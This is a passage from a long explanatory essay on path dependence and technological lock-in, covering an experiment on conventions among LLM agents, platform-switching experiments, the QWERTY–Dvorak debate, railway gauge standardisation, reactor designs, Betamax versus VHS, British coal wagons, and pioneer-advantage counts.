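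In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In most runs, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs and each picked a letter from a list. Each copy gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. It had a record of its last five encounters but no information about the wider population. With ten letters to choose from, populations of three of the four models settled on one letter within 15 rounds, and the oldest model took longer.

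Some letters won much more often than others, even when a single agent showed no preference on its first move. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to their records. In one test, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M. An agent that had played M and then Q without a match went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M without a match went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many encounters, this made M the usual winner.

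The researchers then gave every agent a record that contained only one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

In the Llama 3.1 case, the early choice had no lasting effect because the model's own tendency overrode it. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so they shared the same tendency, unlike a group of people. The agents' short memories also made change easier, because a few encounters with a new letter could push the old one out of an agent's record. For three of the models, the thresholds are based only on conventions that fell within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. All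 four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their thresholds vary so much that they are a poor guide to newer models.

### What the players did not have to give up

Taken alone, the platform results support Liebowitz and Margolis over Arthur. As the pair predicted, well-informed players left the worse platform, even without an owner to subsidise the first to move. But the conditions were unusually favourable to change, because players could see all the payoffs in advance and faced no penalty for switching except the risk of arriving first.

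The head start also gave the first platform no lasting advantage except the players' habits and expectations. Each period's payoffs depended only on where the players were in that period, so the platform gained no equipment, trained users or compatible products from its five periods alone. The four players had chosen it 20 times in total before the second platform opened. If each choice had permanently added 0.1 to its payoff, as in Arthur's first table, the worse platform would have been worth 2 more, which equals the better platform's advantage when all four players are together. Bozzo (2009) made the same general criticism on an economics blog. He thought that payoffs closer to Arthur's could easily produce lock-in in the laboratory, and that Hossain and Morgan had not run that experiment.

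Few researchers have made players pay to switch. Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, did so in a two-player game. Each player chose between two platforms without knowing which combinations were compatible. If the first combination failed, exactly one of them had to switch, and each preferred the other to pay for it. When compatible platforms always succeeded, players were less willing to switch as the cost rose. When even compatible platforms sometimes failed, having to pay made players less willing to switch at the start, but a large charge deterred them no more than a small one. The charge represented the cost of new equipment, revised manuals and retrained staff, which an organisation may take years to pay for.

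The small size of the groups is another reason for caution about the platform results. In a market of four, one person who switches makes up a quarter of the market, which was just enough to overturn a convention in Centola's groups. A railway that converted to a new gauge in the 1840s was a much smaller part of the network, and it could not try the new gauge for one period and switch back in the next.

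## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over it

The players in the platform experiments could switch without losing any skill, but a typist who changes layouts has to learn to type again. QWERTY, named after the first six letters of its top row, dates from 1872 and is still the standard layout for English. Economists have argued since Paul David's 1985 article about how QWERTY became the standard, whether it is worse than the alternatives, and how much of its success was due to chance.

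### From an alphabetical keyboard to QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. David calls him the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Each key swung up a metal bar, called a typebar, with a letter on its end that struck the underside of the paper. Typebars that rose in quick succession tended to collide and jam. The typist could not see the printing point, so if a typebar stuck there, every later keystroke printed the same letter until the typist raised the carriage to look.

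Sholes began with the keys in alphabetical order. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) dates the change to QWERTY to between early 1871 and late 1872. In November 1872 Sholes's partner and financier, James Densmore, wrote to his stepson on a machine with the new layout. Switching took little practice at that stage. Densmore had to unlearn the old layout, but by the end of his second letter he was "beginning to get quite familiar with it". He thought the change made little or no difference, but that it was better to have all the machines alike.

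The arms manufacturer E. Remington and Sons acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873, made small changes to the keyboard and began selling the machine in 1874. It cost $125, and few people bought one. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

Other inventors found ways to print without typebars, which removed the problem of jamming. Two successful machines of this kind, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with a keyboard called the Ideal. Its home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

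### How typing lessons could have decided the market

David's explanation is touch typing, which means typing from memory without looking at the keys. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its first teachers and manuals used Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted typewriters that the available typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. QWERTY machines and QWERTY typists therefore made each other more valuable as their numbers grew. Few firms had a reason to train typists on another layout, because a typist could take the skill to a different employer.

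In David's account, QWERTY's lead was small when this process began. He treats people learning to type as adopters in a version of Arthur's model, and adds that a small lead might have been enough for QWERTY to win if buyers and learners expected it to.

The cost of retraining typists grew with their number, while it became cheap for manufacturers to switch layouts because machines without typebars could take any layout. By the mid-1890s, manufacturers profited by adapting their machines to the typists, although the engineering reason for QWERTY was disappearing.

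David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". His evidence came from a later rival, a keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, and his colleague W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. They wanted both hands to do equal work and the fingers to stay out of each other's way, according to Time's *Digraphic Typewriter*. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted Apple's advertised promise of 20–40% faster typing.

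### The case against the Dvorak evidence

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard in a 1990 article, *The Fable of the Keys*. A 1944 Navy report had claimed that typists improved eleven times as fast when retrained on the Dvorak keyboard as on the standard one. But Lieutenant Commander Dvorak had conducted the study and written the report himself, as Galbraith and Kay recount. He stood to earn licence fees if the government adopted his patented keyboard. The Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order.

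In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, published another study. The lead researcher, Earl Strong, compared typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard with typists who received extra training on QWERTY. The Dvorak typists were less accurate in one-minute and five-minute tests, and Strong advised the government not to switch. He tested only 20 typists, but he compared the two options an employer would have.

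Liebowitz and Margolis also cited three ergonomic studies, which put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. According to Puffert, Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated from several later studies that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient.

The size of the advantage determines whether retraining is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a typist types for four hours a day and needs 100 hours to retrain:

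| Gain in speed | Time saved each day | Working days to recover 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69 minutes | 88 |
| 10% | 22 minutes | 275 |
| 5% | 11 minutes | 525 |

At 5%, an employer who paid for retraining would need the typist to stay more than two years. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's point here, and that switching would cost existing typists more than they would gain.

Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so their choice of QWERTY is harder to explain. *Time* reported that children at the University of Chicago's elementary school learned to type twice as fast on the Dvorak keyboard, according to their teachers. Most manufacturers offered the layout, but they had sold only 1,000 machines with it. The economist Neil Kay points out in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) that an advantage of 2–6% would normally be enough to win customers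 in a competitive market. If the ergonomic studies are right, something other than quality was holding Dvorak back, most likely the fact that a child who learned it would find QWERTY in almost every office.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued against a popular story that QWERTY succeeded because of a single typing contest, and showed that typists using other keyboards had won contests too. David thought the contest mattered mainly because it showed that touch typing worked, at a time when teachers offered it only on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis largely did not answer his account of the typing schools.

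Liebowitz and Margolis argued that manufacturers could have supplied training with their machines, but Puffert replies that they gave no evidence that any manufacturer did so when QWERTY became dominant. Liebowitz and Margolis also inferred from the fierce competition among manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout. But manufacturers would have adopted it just as readily if its only advantage was a larger supply of trained typists. To settle the matter, a historian would need to find out how much early typing instruction came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools.

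### What the typebars needed

Kay instead worked out what the layout did for Sholes's machine. Its 44 typebars hung in a circle, and adjacent typebars were the most likely to jam. One half of the circle took characters alternately from the keyboard's top two rows, and the other half from the bottom two. The top row held numbers and punctuation, so most letters in the second row had one of these on each side in the circle. In all, 12 letters were protected by having no letter beside them, and the other 14 had at least one letter as a neighbour.

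Kay then searched an electronic copy of Mark Twain's roughly 145,000-word *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters that would have used neighbouring typebars in succession. Galbraith and Kay give the corresponding count for Dvorak.

| Layout on Sholes's machine | Neighbouring typebars used in succession | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY, 1873 version | 146 | Once in 1,000 words |
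| Dvorak | 2,358 | Once in 61 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | Once in 26 words |

Kay shows that a list of the most common letter pairs would have been of little use to Sholes, though many histories claim that he used one to decide which letters to move apart. If the typebars are in random order, two given letters have a 41/43 chance, or about 95%, of not being neighbours. The chance that a dozen pairs are all apart is then about 56% if they are treated as independent (Kay gives 52%). The alphabetical layout also separates all the pairs on three lists that Kay checked. It does badly because it leaves together some pairs that are only fairly common, such as LU and UL, which occur 2,214 times in Twain's book. Kay infers that Sholes instead looked for letters that hardly ever occur together and made them neighbours.

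Kay is less convincing on another old story, that Remington put all the letters of TYPEWRITER in one row to help its salesmen. He calculates that a random arrangement would put them in the top letter row only about once in 5,000 times, and concludes that someone did it on purpose. But the word's seven different letters are all among the 12 that the layout protects from jamming, and nine of those 12 positions are in the top letter row. If Sholes had already chosen the 12 letters to prevent jams, the chance rises to one in 22. Galbraith and Kay now doubt the story too, because Densmore, not Sholes, seems to have coined the word "typewriter".

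The counts are good evidence that QWERTY suited the machine of 1873 far better than Dvorak would have. They cannot explain why QWERTY beat the Ideal keyboard in the 1890s, because the Hammond and the Blickensderfer had no typebars to jam. They are also compatible with David's account, in which Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

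Kay has drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2011 he thought the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur, since QWERTY had been an excellent solution to a temporary problem. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, he argued that the layout could no longer serve as the standard example of path dependence, because it was neither an accident nor a mistake. But he still relied on David's and Arthur's feedback mechanisms to explain how it spread.

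Kay also published the test in a 2013 journal article, *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*. In a published reply, Arthur observed that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. That helps explain why both sides care so much about a few per cent of typing speed, since an inferior standard would be an argument for government intervention and an efficient one an argument against it.

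### What Densmore's papers reveal

Galbraith and Kay looked for direct evidence of the inventors' reasons. They photographed and indexed about 600 letters, financial records, patent applications and legal documents from Densmore's papers in the Milwaukee Public Museum. Only a few mention the keyboard layout, and only briefly. Densmore's letter of November 1872 records the change but gives no reason for it.

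The papers count against the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. He wrote about speed repeatedly, and in 1877 he was willing to believe that the machine could reach 200 words a minute, though a year later he was using a standard of 25. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* points out that a slow keyboard would also have been useless to telegraph operators, who had to type incoming Morse code as fast as the sender transmitted it.

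Galbraith and Kay think the silence about the layout was a commercial strategy. Sholes's 1878 patent shows QWERTY in a drawing, but its claims cover only the mechanism. He could have tried to patent QWERTY, as Dvorak later did for his own layout in a patent with 13 claims, but he would have had to publish the rule behind it. Galbraith and Kay believe that Sholes and Densmore kept the rule as a trade secret and used the drawing to stop anyone else from patenting the layout.

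This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Partners who shared a secret could still have mentioned it in private letters to each other. A simpler explanation is that they thought the layout was unimportant, as Densmore's letter suggests, and Galbraith and Kay themselves describe it as one technical fix among many. Nobody owned QWERTY, so rival manufacturers could copy it without paying a licence fee. Dvorak did own his layout and could in principle have subsidised its first users, as Liebowitz and Margolis's theory suggests. But if his layout was only a few per cent better, he would have struggled to recover the money.

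### How the layout outlived the typebars

When manufacturers adapted the typewriter for other languages, they changed only a few letters. On Remington's machines, the Z typebar hung between A and S. This rarely mattered in English, but Italian has many words like *piazza* and *grazie*. The Italian layout, QZERTY, swaps Z with W. The French layout, AZERTY, makes the same swap and also exchanges A and Q, while the German layout, QWERTZ, swaps Z with Y. Kay counted how often these differences would have brought neighbouring typebars together in one novel from each language:

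| Novel | QWERTY | QZERTY | AZERTY | QWERTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, *A Tale of Two Cities* | 52 | 3,774 | 396 | 2,085 |
| Italian, *I promessi sposi* | 3,375 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| French, *Madame Bovary* | 46 | 6 | 2 | 819 |
| German, *Die Chronik der Sperlingsgasse* | 146 | 1,169 | 42 | 14 |
| Spanish, *Pedro Sánchez* | 1,330 | 1 | 0 | 700 |

The swaps made a large difference in Italian and a small one in French. Spanish would have benefited from a change too, but Spanish-speaking countries use QWERTY. Kay suggests that the market was too small to justify a separate layout and that American exporters supplied the one they already had.

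French typists also inherited a detail with no practical benefit. M is to the right of L on a French keyboard, where Sholes had put it in 1873, although it moved to the bottom row of the American keyboard in the 1880s. Kay checked the letter pairs this move affected and found none of them in *Madame Bovary*. He thinks Remington based the French layout on its earlier model.

Changes in typewriter design soon removed QWERTY's mechanical advantage. In 1897 Underwood introduced a machine that struck the front of the paper, so typists could see what they were writing. It had a different typebar arrangement, and letters that Sholes had kept apart could now jam. According to Kay, the Dvorak layout would have jammed less often than QWERTY on these machines. Underwood used QWERTY anyway, and Kay attributes this to the lock-in that David and Arthur described. The choice is strong evidence for lock-in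 because the company had redesigned nearly everything else.

IBM's Selectric typewriter of 1961 replaced the typebars with a rotating ball, which ended jamming for every layout. Computers then allowed software to set the layout. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to a layout close to Dvorak, though David doubted that many people would use it. Galbraith and Kay argue that because anyone can now rearrange a keyboard at no cost, QWERTY's dominance shows that users are content with it and not trapped by history. However, while free software removes the cost of new equipment, users still have to learn the new layout and will find QWERTY on everyone else's computer.

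People type on phones with their thumbs or a single finger, so touch-typing skills are of little use. But they already know where the letters are on a QWERTY keyboard, which gives them a reason to prefer the same layout. Dvorak offers less benefit on a phone because its inventors designed it for ten fingers.

### Whether it lasted, whether it is worse and whether it was an accident

QWERTY counts as "kept" on the scale of four fates, because only the letters C, X and M have moved on the American keyboard since 1873.

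QWERTY is probably slightly worse than Dvorak for people who type with all ten fingers, though the evidence is mixed. Galbraith and Kay scored layouts on how well they let the hands alternate, which makes typing faster, and QWERTY got 15 points to Dvorak's 11. But the score covered only ten common letter pairs and five three-letter sequences. Each three-letter sequence was worth two points, so a different result on two of them would have closed the gap. Galbraith and Kay also cite a model of finger movements in which Dvorak is slightly ahead. For most people the difference hardly matters, because even among trained typists only a small percentage use all ten fingers. In a study of 168,000 volunteers that Galbraith and Kay describe, the largest group was slow, careful typists, who have little to gain from a faster layout.

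Sholes chose the layout deliberately, since it puts so few common letter pairs on neighbouring typebars that the result is hard to explain by luck. But preventing jams did not require this exact order of letters. Galbraith and Kay found ten swaps, such as V with J, that would also have kept common pairs off neighbouring typebars. The run DFGHJKL in the middle row is probably left over from the alphabetical keyboard.

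QWERTY's victory depended more on chance than its design did. Kay maintains that QWERTY would beat Dvorak every time if history ran again, but its competitor in the 1890s was the Ideal keyboard. David's account implies that the Ideal could have become the standard if the first teachers of touch typing had used it. Typists would probably have settled on a common layout in any case, but which one seems to have depended heavily on the machine their teachers used.

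Sholes kept looking for a better arrangement. Kay (2013) argues in *QWERTY and the Search for Optimality* that one of QWERTY's developers used the same secret rule in later attempts to improve on it. In 1889, the year before he died, Sholes applied for a patent on a keyboard that began XPMCH, according to Language Log. By then, schools across the United States were teaching typing on QWERTY.

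## Railway gauges, reactors and other case histories

Typists couldn't all change keyboards at once because they worked for thousands of separate employers, but railway companies could sometimes change gauge together. On 31 May 1886 the railways of the southern United States stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours their crews narrowed about 13,000 miles of track by three inches. Early designs for reactors, video recorders and coal wagons also became hard to change. Comparing their histories helps to explain why some of these designs survived and others didn't.

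### How railway gauges multiplied

Stephenson's gauge spread through Britain as new lines adopted it to connect with his, his protégés took it to other regions, and other engineers copied it as the best practice of the day. According to Puffert, Parliament also briefly wrote it into the acts that authorised new railways. Stephenson himself introduced it to Belgium, and some engineers elsewhere in Europe built their track to fit British locomotives.

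American engineers copied Stephenson's gauge less carefully. Engineers from the Baltimore and Ohio, the continent's first commercial railway, visited England in 1829 and widened their planned gauge from 4 feet 6 inches to match his. Others learned from his example only that the rails should be about five feet apart. By 1832 American railways had four gauges between 4 feet 8.5 inches and 5 feet, and rolling stock built for the narrower gauges could not run on the widest.

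Differing gauges seemed harmless, because few people expected lines that served separate cities and ports to meet. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) describes how casually promoters could choose a gauge. Those of one early Ohio line reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because they admired its whistle. They built their track to fit its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches, and most of the state's railways followed.

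Later gauges were deliberate attempts at improvement. In the mid-1830s some British locomotive builders found that Stephenson's gauge left too little room for powerful engines that were easy to maintain. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway and argued that its territory would need to exchange little traffic with other lines. The Erie Railroad in New York chose 6 feet, partly for speed and partly to keep traffic from leaving its system. Within about twenty years, new locomotive designs removed much of the advantage of a broad gauge. Narrow gauges became fashionable from 1871. They suited mountains because their trains could take sharper curves, but their promoters also expected savings that never came.

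### How North America settled on one gauge

By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Puffert calculated how much of the whole North American network a train could reach, from an average starting point, without meeting a change of gauge:

| Year | 1855 | 1865 | 1870 | 1875 | 1880 | 1885 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the network within reach | 17% | 18% | 42% | 55% | 65% | 68% | 90% |

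The jump between 1865 and 1870 came mainly from links between three regions that already used Stephenson's gauge. Two unconnected networks, each with 20% of the track, add 4 percentage points each to this average, or 8 in total. Once linked, they add 16, so converting a short stretch of track can raise the average substantially.

Railways built these links to carry grain. By 1870 about half of the Midwest's large grain shipments to the coast went by rail, and most of them began and ended on Stephenson's gauge but had to cross Ohio or Ontario on a different one. Two American railways therefore paid a substantial share of the cost of a third rail on Canada's Great Western Railway (a different company from Brunel's). In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad took long leases on three lines across Ohio. It then widened its own track by half an inch and narrowed the leased track by half an inch, so that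 the remaining differences were small enough for trains to cross from one line to another.

Railways in the South still used a 5-foot gauge. A railway in the interior could not feasibly convert alone, and one on the northern edge would have gained little, because the break in gauge would only have moved to the other end of its line. But a few large companies with strong connections outside the region converted between 1881 and 1885, which put their competitors at a disadvantage.

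Most of the remaining companies belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates, which gave them an unusual way to act together. In February 1886 the cartel's members agreed on the dates for a joint conversion (Gross 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*). *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, a contemporary account on Chest of Books, describes a kind of rehearsal about a week beforehand, in which one company converted some 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, and sent men from its other divisions to watch and help.

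Gross checked the scale of the change in an annual directory of railways and found that the length of 5-foot track in the South fell by 13,006 miles between 1885 and 1887. Puffert adds more than 1,500 miles of branch lines and sidings that the companies converted a few days before or after the main dates. Converting the rolling stock took several months. Even so, the work was remarkably fast compared with Robert Stephenson's in England, where he had needed six weeks for 88 miles.

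The work was also cheap, because most of the cost of a railway goes into the roadbed, which the crews didn't have to change. Gross puts the total at $1.2 million or more, which is about $92 a mile. Another company spent nearly twice as much per mile, but its total was only about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge.

The cartel let its members plan the change together and profit from it. On the shortest route in Gross's data, rail traffic rose by about 50% after the conversion and steamship traffic fell by about 30%. Freight rates did not change, so the railways kept their savings. Gross thinks that without a cartel or mergers the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. But the first large companies to convert had done so without waiting for the cartel, so some of their competitors would probably have followed anyway.

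### Why the early gauges won and Spain kept its own

Puffert found that wherever railways with different gauges settled on a common one, it was one of the earliest. This happened because new lines nearly always copied their neighbours' gauge, so the early gauges had the most time to spread. When regions later converted, they adopted the gauge of the largest network within reach, which had usually grown from one of those early lines.

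Puffert also simulated the process with 256 local railways on a square grid and two possible gauges. Each new railway's gauge depended on its engineer's preference and the value of connecting to existing lines, and the railway could convert later if the gain exceeded the cost. One run ended with 176 railways on the broad gauge and 80 on the narrow. He then shifted the engineers' preferences just enough to change one railway's choice. Neighbouring railways adopted the same gauge, which joined two narrow-gauge regions, and eventually all 256 railways used the narrow gauge.

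The historical finding is weaker than it may sound, because four of the nine gauges that Puffert lists for North America date from 1830–32 and could each be called "one of the earliest". Being first in a region was not enough for a gauge to prevail there either. Most of the pioneering lines in the South used Stephenson's gauge, but none grew into a large network. The 5-foot gauge prevailed there because Charleston merchants promoted a long route to the Mississippi, and other lines then connected to it.

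In Europe, some countries gave up their own gauges much sooner than others. The Netherlands began with 1,945 mm and lost trade to Belgium, which had through connections to Germany. The Dutch converted in the 1850s, when Prussia showed interest in a link to Dutch ports. Norway introduced a narrow gauge in 1862 and converted those lines gradually after 1900, when it wanted a national network with international connections. Spain chose 1,672 mm because its engineers thought a broad gauge more advanced. It exchanged little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until its network was large, so it had little reason to convert while conversion was cheap. By about 2001, the estimated cost of converting was $5 billion.

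Spain has kept its own gauge on part of its network, but it built its high-speed lines to Stephenson's gauge so that they could connect with France. During routine maintenance, it also began laying concrete sleepers that can take either gauge, which lowers the cost of converting later.

The cost of changing gauge can grow quickly, as it did in Australia. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded two neighbouring colonies to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then appointed a new engineer and changed its own plan to Stephenson's gauge. Correcting the mismatch would have cost £15,000–£20,000 in 1853, when the lines were far from meeting. The estimate rose to £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913, at least 600 times the 1853 figure.

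### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to carry heat from its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas coolant with graphite. The US developed light-water reactors for submarines. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), attributes their dominance in power stations largely to early adoption and heavy development. As Puffert summarises the argument, the US rushed the submarine design into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology mattered more to it than finding the most efficient reactor.

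Light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power, but in the first years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to do so, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make the gas-graphite design the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Bupp and Derian, according to which the last gas-graphite reactor was sold to Spain in 1967 and no manufacturer offered one ten years later. By the end of 1975, the only possible competitor left to light water was Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU.

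Cowan argues that light-water reactors persisted because engineers learned from each plant they built. Suppose every doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. If the first light-water plant costs 100, the 64th costs 53. A rival that is 20% cheaper at the same stage of development starts at 80, and its plants don't cost less than 53 until the 16th. Even if light-water plants stay at 53, buyers of the rival's first 15 plants pay about 114 more in total than they would have for light water. That is roughly the price of two light-water plants, and a country that orders only a few reactors has no reason to pay it.

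In a later model by Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals more about how good it is. A cautious buyer then has two reasons to choose the design with the longest record, and a better design may never be tried enough for buyers to learn that it is better. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a planner who valued the information could pay for more trials, so the failure could in principle be corrected.

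Cowan argued on scientific and engineering grounds that another design might have been superior with the same amount of development. This is difficult to test, because no other design received that much. Britain and France promoted gas-graphite for 15 years and sold some plants, but could not make it the world standard. Their failure is some evidence against gas-graphite, but little evidence about designs that had less support.

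On the scale of four fates, light-water reactors count as kept and gas-graphite reactors as replaced. Light water is still the standard in 2026, and heavy-water reactors, most of them in Canada and India, are the largest group of exceptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that pressurised-water reactors, the main light-water type, are also the most common type under construction.

### Betamax and VHS

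Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975, the year before JVC introduced VHS, and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The machines were very similar, and when Sony's representatives saw JVC's in April 1976, one of them called it a copy of Betamax, according to a history that Liebowitz and Margolis quote. The main difference was that Sony made a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour of tape, while JVC made a larger one that held two.

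Sony soon doubled Betamax's recording time. But the American manufacturer RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, which takes about three hours. Within six weeks JVC's parent company, Matsushita, had built one that could record for four hours, and RCA put it on sale in the summer of 1977. By the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the US, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern. VHS had replaced Betamax, although Betamax had led only while the market was small.

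In 1990, Arthur attributed VHS's victory over Betamax to film rentals. Shops stocked more titles for the format with more users, and new buyers chose the format with more titles. Puffert reports that Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, found that rentals became important only after VHS already had a strong lead. They also found that this feedback was real and that it explains why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax instead of keeping it as an alternative.

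One account traces VHS's lead over Betamax to three early decisions. JVC shared its format with several large manufacturers while Sony had no major partner, the VHS group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity, and JVC chose longer playing time over a smaller cassette. Manufacturers and distributors then joined VHS partly because they saw others joining and expected it to become the standard. In this account, the outcome was path-dependent well before rental shops opened.

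Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win almost entirely to its longer playing time. They note that both sides matched each other's prices and improvements, and that the switch from Betamax to VHS happened separately in the US, Europe and Japan. They also reject the common belief that Betamax had a better picture. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two preferred VHS's picture, one preferred Betamax's and one found no difference. On their reading, consumers moved to the format they liked better even though Betamax had a head start.

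The accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, because VHS's longer playing time helped JVC's side win RCA as a partner. They differ mainly on whether that advantage was temporary. Betamax could record for five hours by the early 1980s, so Puffert regards its earlier inability to hold a football game as a temporary limitation with a lasting effect. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that VHS's larger cassette was a permanent advantage, because the tape could run faster for any given playing time, which gave a better picture. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market and found no critical mass beyond which a format's lead became irreversible.

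Accounts of the home video format war all agree that Sony's Betamax, the first successful format, lost to JVC's VHS. Early buyers who only wanted to tape television programmes did not need anyone else to own the same machine, so Sony's existing customers gave new ones little reason to choose Betamax. JVC did not profit much from winning, because it had shared its technology so freely.

### Britain's coal wagons

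The economist Thorstein Veblen complained in 1915 about the "silly little bobtailed carriages" that carried coal on British railways. No single inventor was responsible for them. In the mid-nineteenth century, mine ownership of the wagons had suited both the railways and the mining companies, and the track, terminals and sidings had been built for small ones. The alternative was a fleet of larger, modern wagons under the railways' control.

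Historians disagree about how bad the small wagons were. Puffert reports that Van Vleck defended them as a crude form of just-in-time delivery, which spared coal users the cost of carting small loads by road from a larger wagon. Scott replied that few users benefited from small deliveries. The wagons were also in poor condition, with outdated brakes and lubrication. Scott estimated that replacing them and the associated infrastructure would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, with a social return of about 24% a year, enough to recover the investment in roughly four years.

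Much of the gap between Van Vleck's and Scott's estimates comes from one assumption. Van Vleck calculated the gain from scrapping the small wagons while leaving ownership and regulations unchanged. Scott included the savings from changing those too, so his figures are better evidence about the whole arrangement than about wagon size.

The railways could not collect most of this return. The law required them either to carry the mines' old wagons at set rates or to pay the wagons' owners heavy compensation. They would also have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone, which would have required many separate owners to agree. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, and were then quickly replaced.

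The wagons stayed in use for decades after Veblen pointed out the problem. The case is one of the best candidates for what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, in which people could have corrected a known mistake. But Scott did not ask whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law and the ownership, so it may still fail their test.

### What made change possible

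A central authority helped only when it covered everyone who had to pay. British nationalisation covered them all, and so, in effect, did the southern cartel and the Pennsylvania Railroad's leases. In Australia, each government owned its own railway, and the governments argued for decades over how to divide the cost. A central authority can also choose badly. In 1851, Canadian legislators imposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches on a railway that had planned to use Stephenson's gauge, and railways had to undo the choice within about twenty years.

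Adapters made conversion easier in some places and less urgent in others. The Erie Railroad finished a third rail along its main line in 1878, which let more than 20 connected companies convert their branches when it suited them and use up their old locomotives. Brunel's Great Western also laid a third rail and kept its broad gauge for over fifty years. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried cars with adjustable wheels, found they worked poorly, and converted its track soon afterwards. With better wheels, it might have kept its old gauge for longer.

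Sometimes the old choice stops working. Cowan and Gunby studied farmers who could control pests with chemicals or predatory insects. Chemicals drift onto neighbouring fields and kill the predators, so a whole district has to use the same method, and persuading everyone to change is difficult. According to Puffert, new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken this local lock-in without agreement among the farmers.

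We can't estimate from these histories how often early choices last. Economists wrote about VHS and the coal wagons because they were useful in an argument, so the sample is biased. Railways provide many regional outcomes to compare, but the outcomes are not independent because so many of the engineers had learned from the same few British lines. The estimate also depends on which failures the historian counts. The usual story of the video recorder includes two formats, one of which became the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis mention six other machines, including Cartrivision, that companies tried to sell for home use in the early 1970s. Counting those lowers the share that became the standard from one in two to one in eight.

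## Counts across many products of how often pioneers and first designs last

Marketing researchers have counted failures as well as successes for many products besides the video recorder. They mostly count firms, because it is easier to find out who sold a product than how it was designed. In the best-known count, *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to fax machines.

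### How often the first seller survived

Golder and Tellis defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and counted it as failed if it stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and looked for accounts written while each market was still developing. In 1967, for instance, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a "Pioneer in restaurant franchising", although a modern reader would probably think of McDonald's.

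Fourteen of the products, such as tea, soap and flour, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. The results for the other 36 were:

| Categories | Number | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers still leading | Pioneers' mean market share, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 17 (47%) | 4 (11%) | 10% |
| Began before the Second World War | 20 | 10 (50%) | 3 (15%) | 13% |
| Began after it | 16 | 7 (44%) | 1 (6%) | 7% |
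| Durable goods | 18 | 12 (67%) | 2 (11%) | 7% |
| Non-durable goods | 18 | 5 (28%) | 2 (11%) | 13% |

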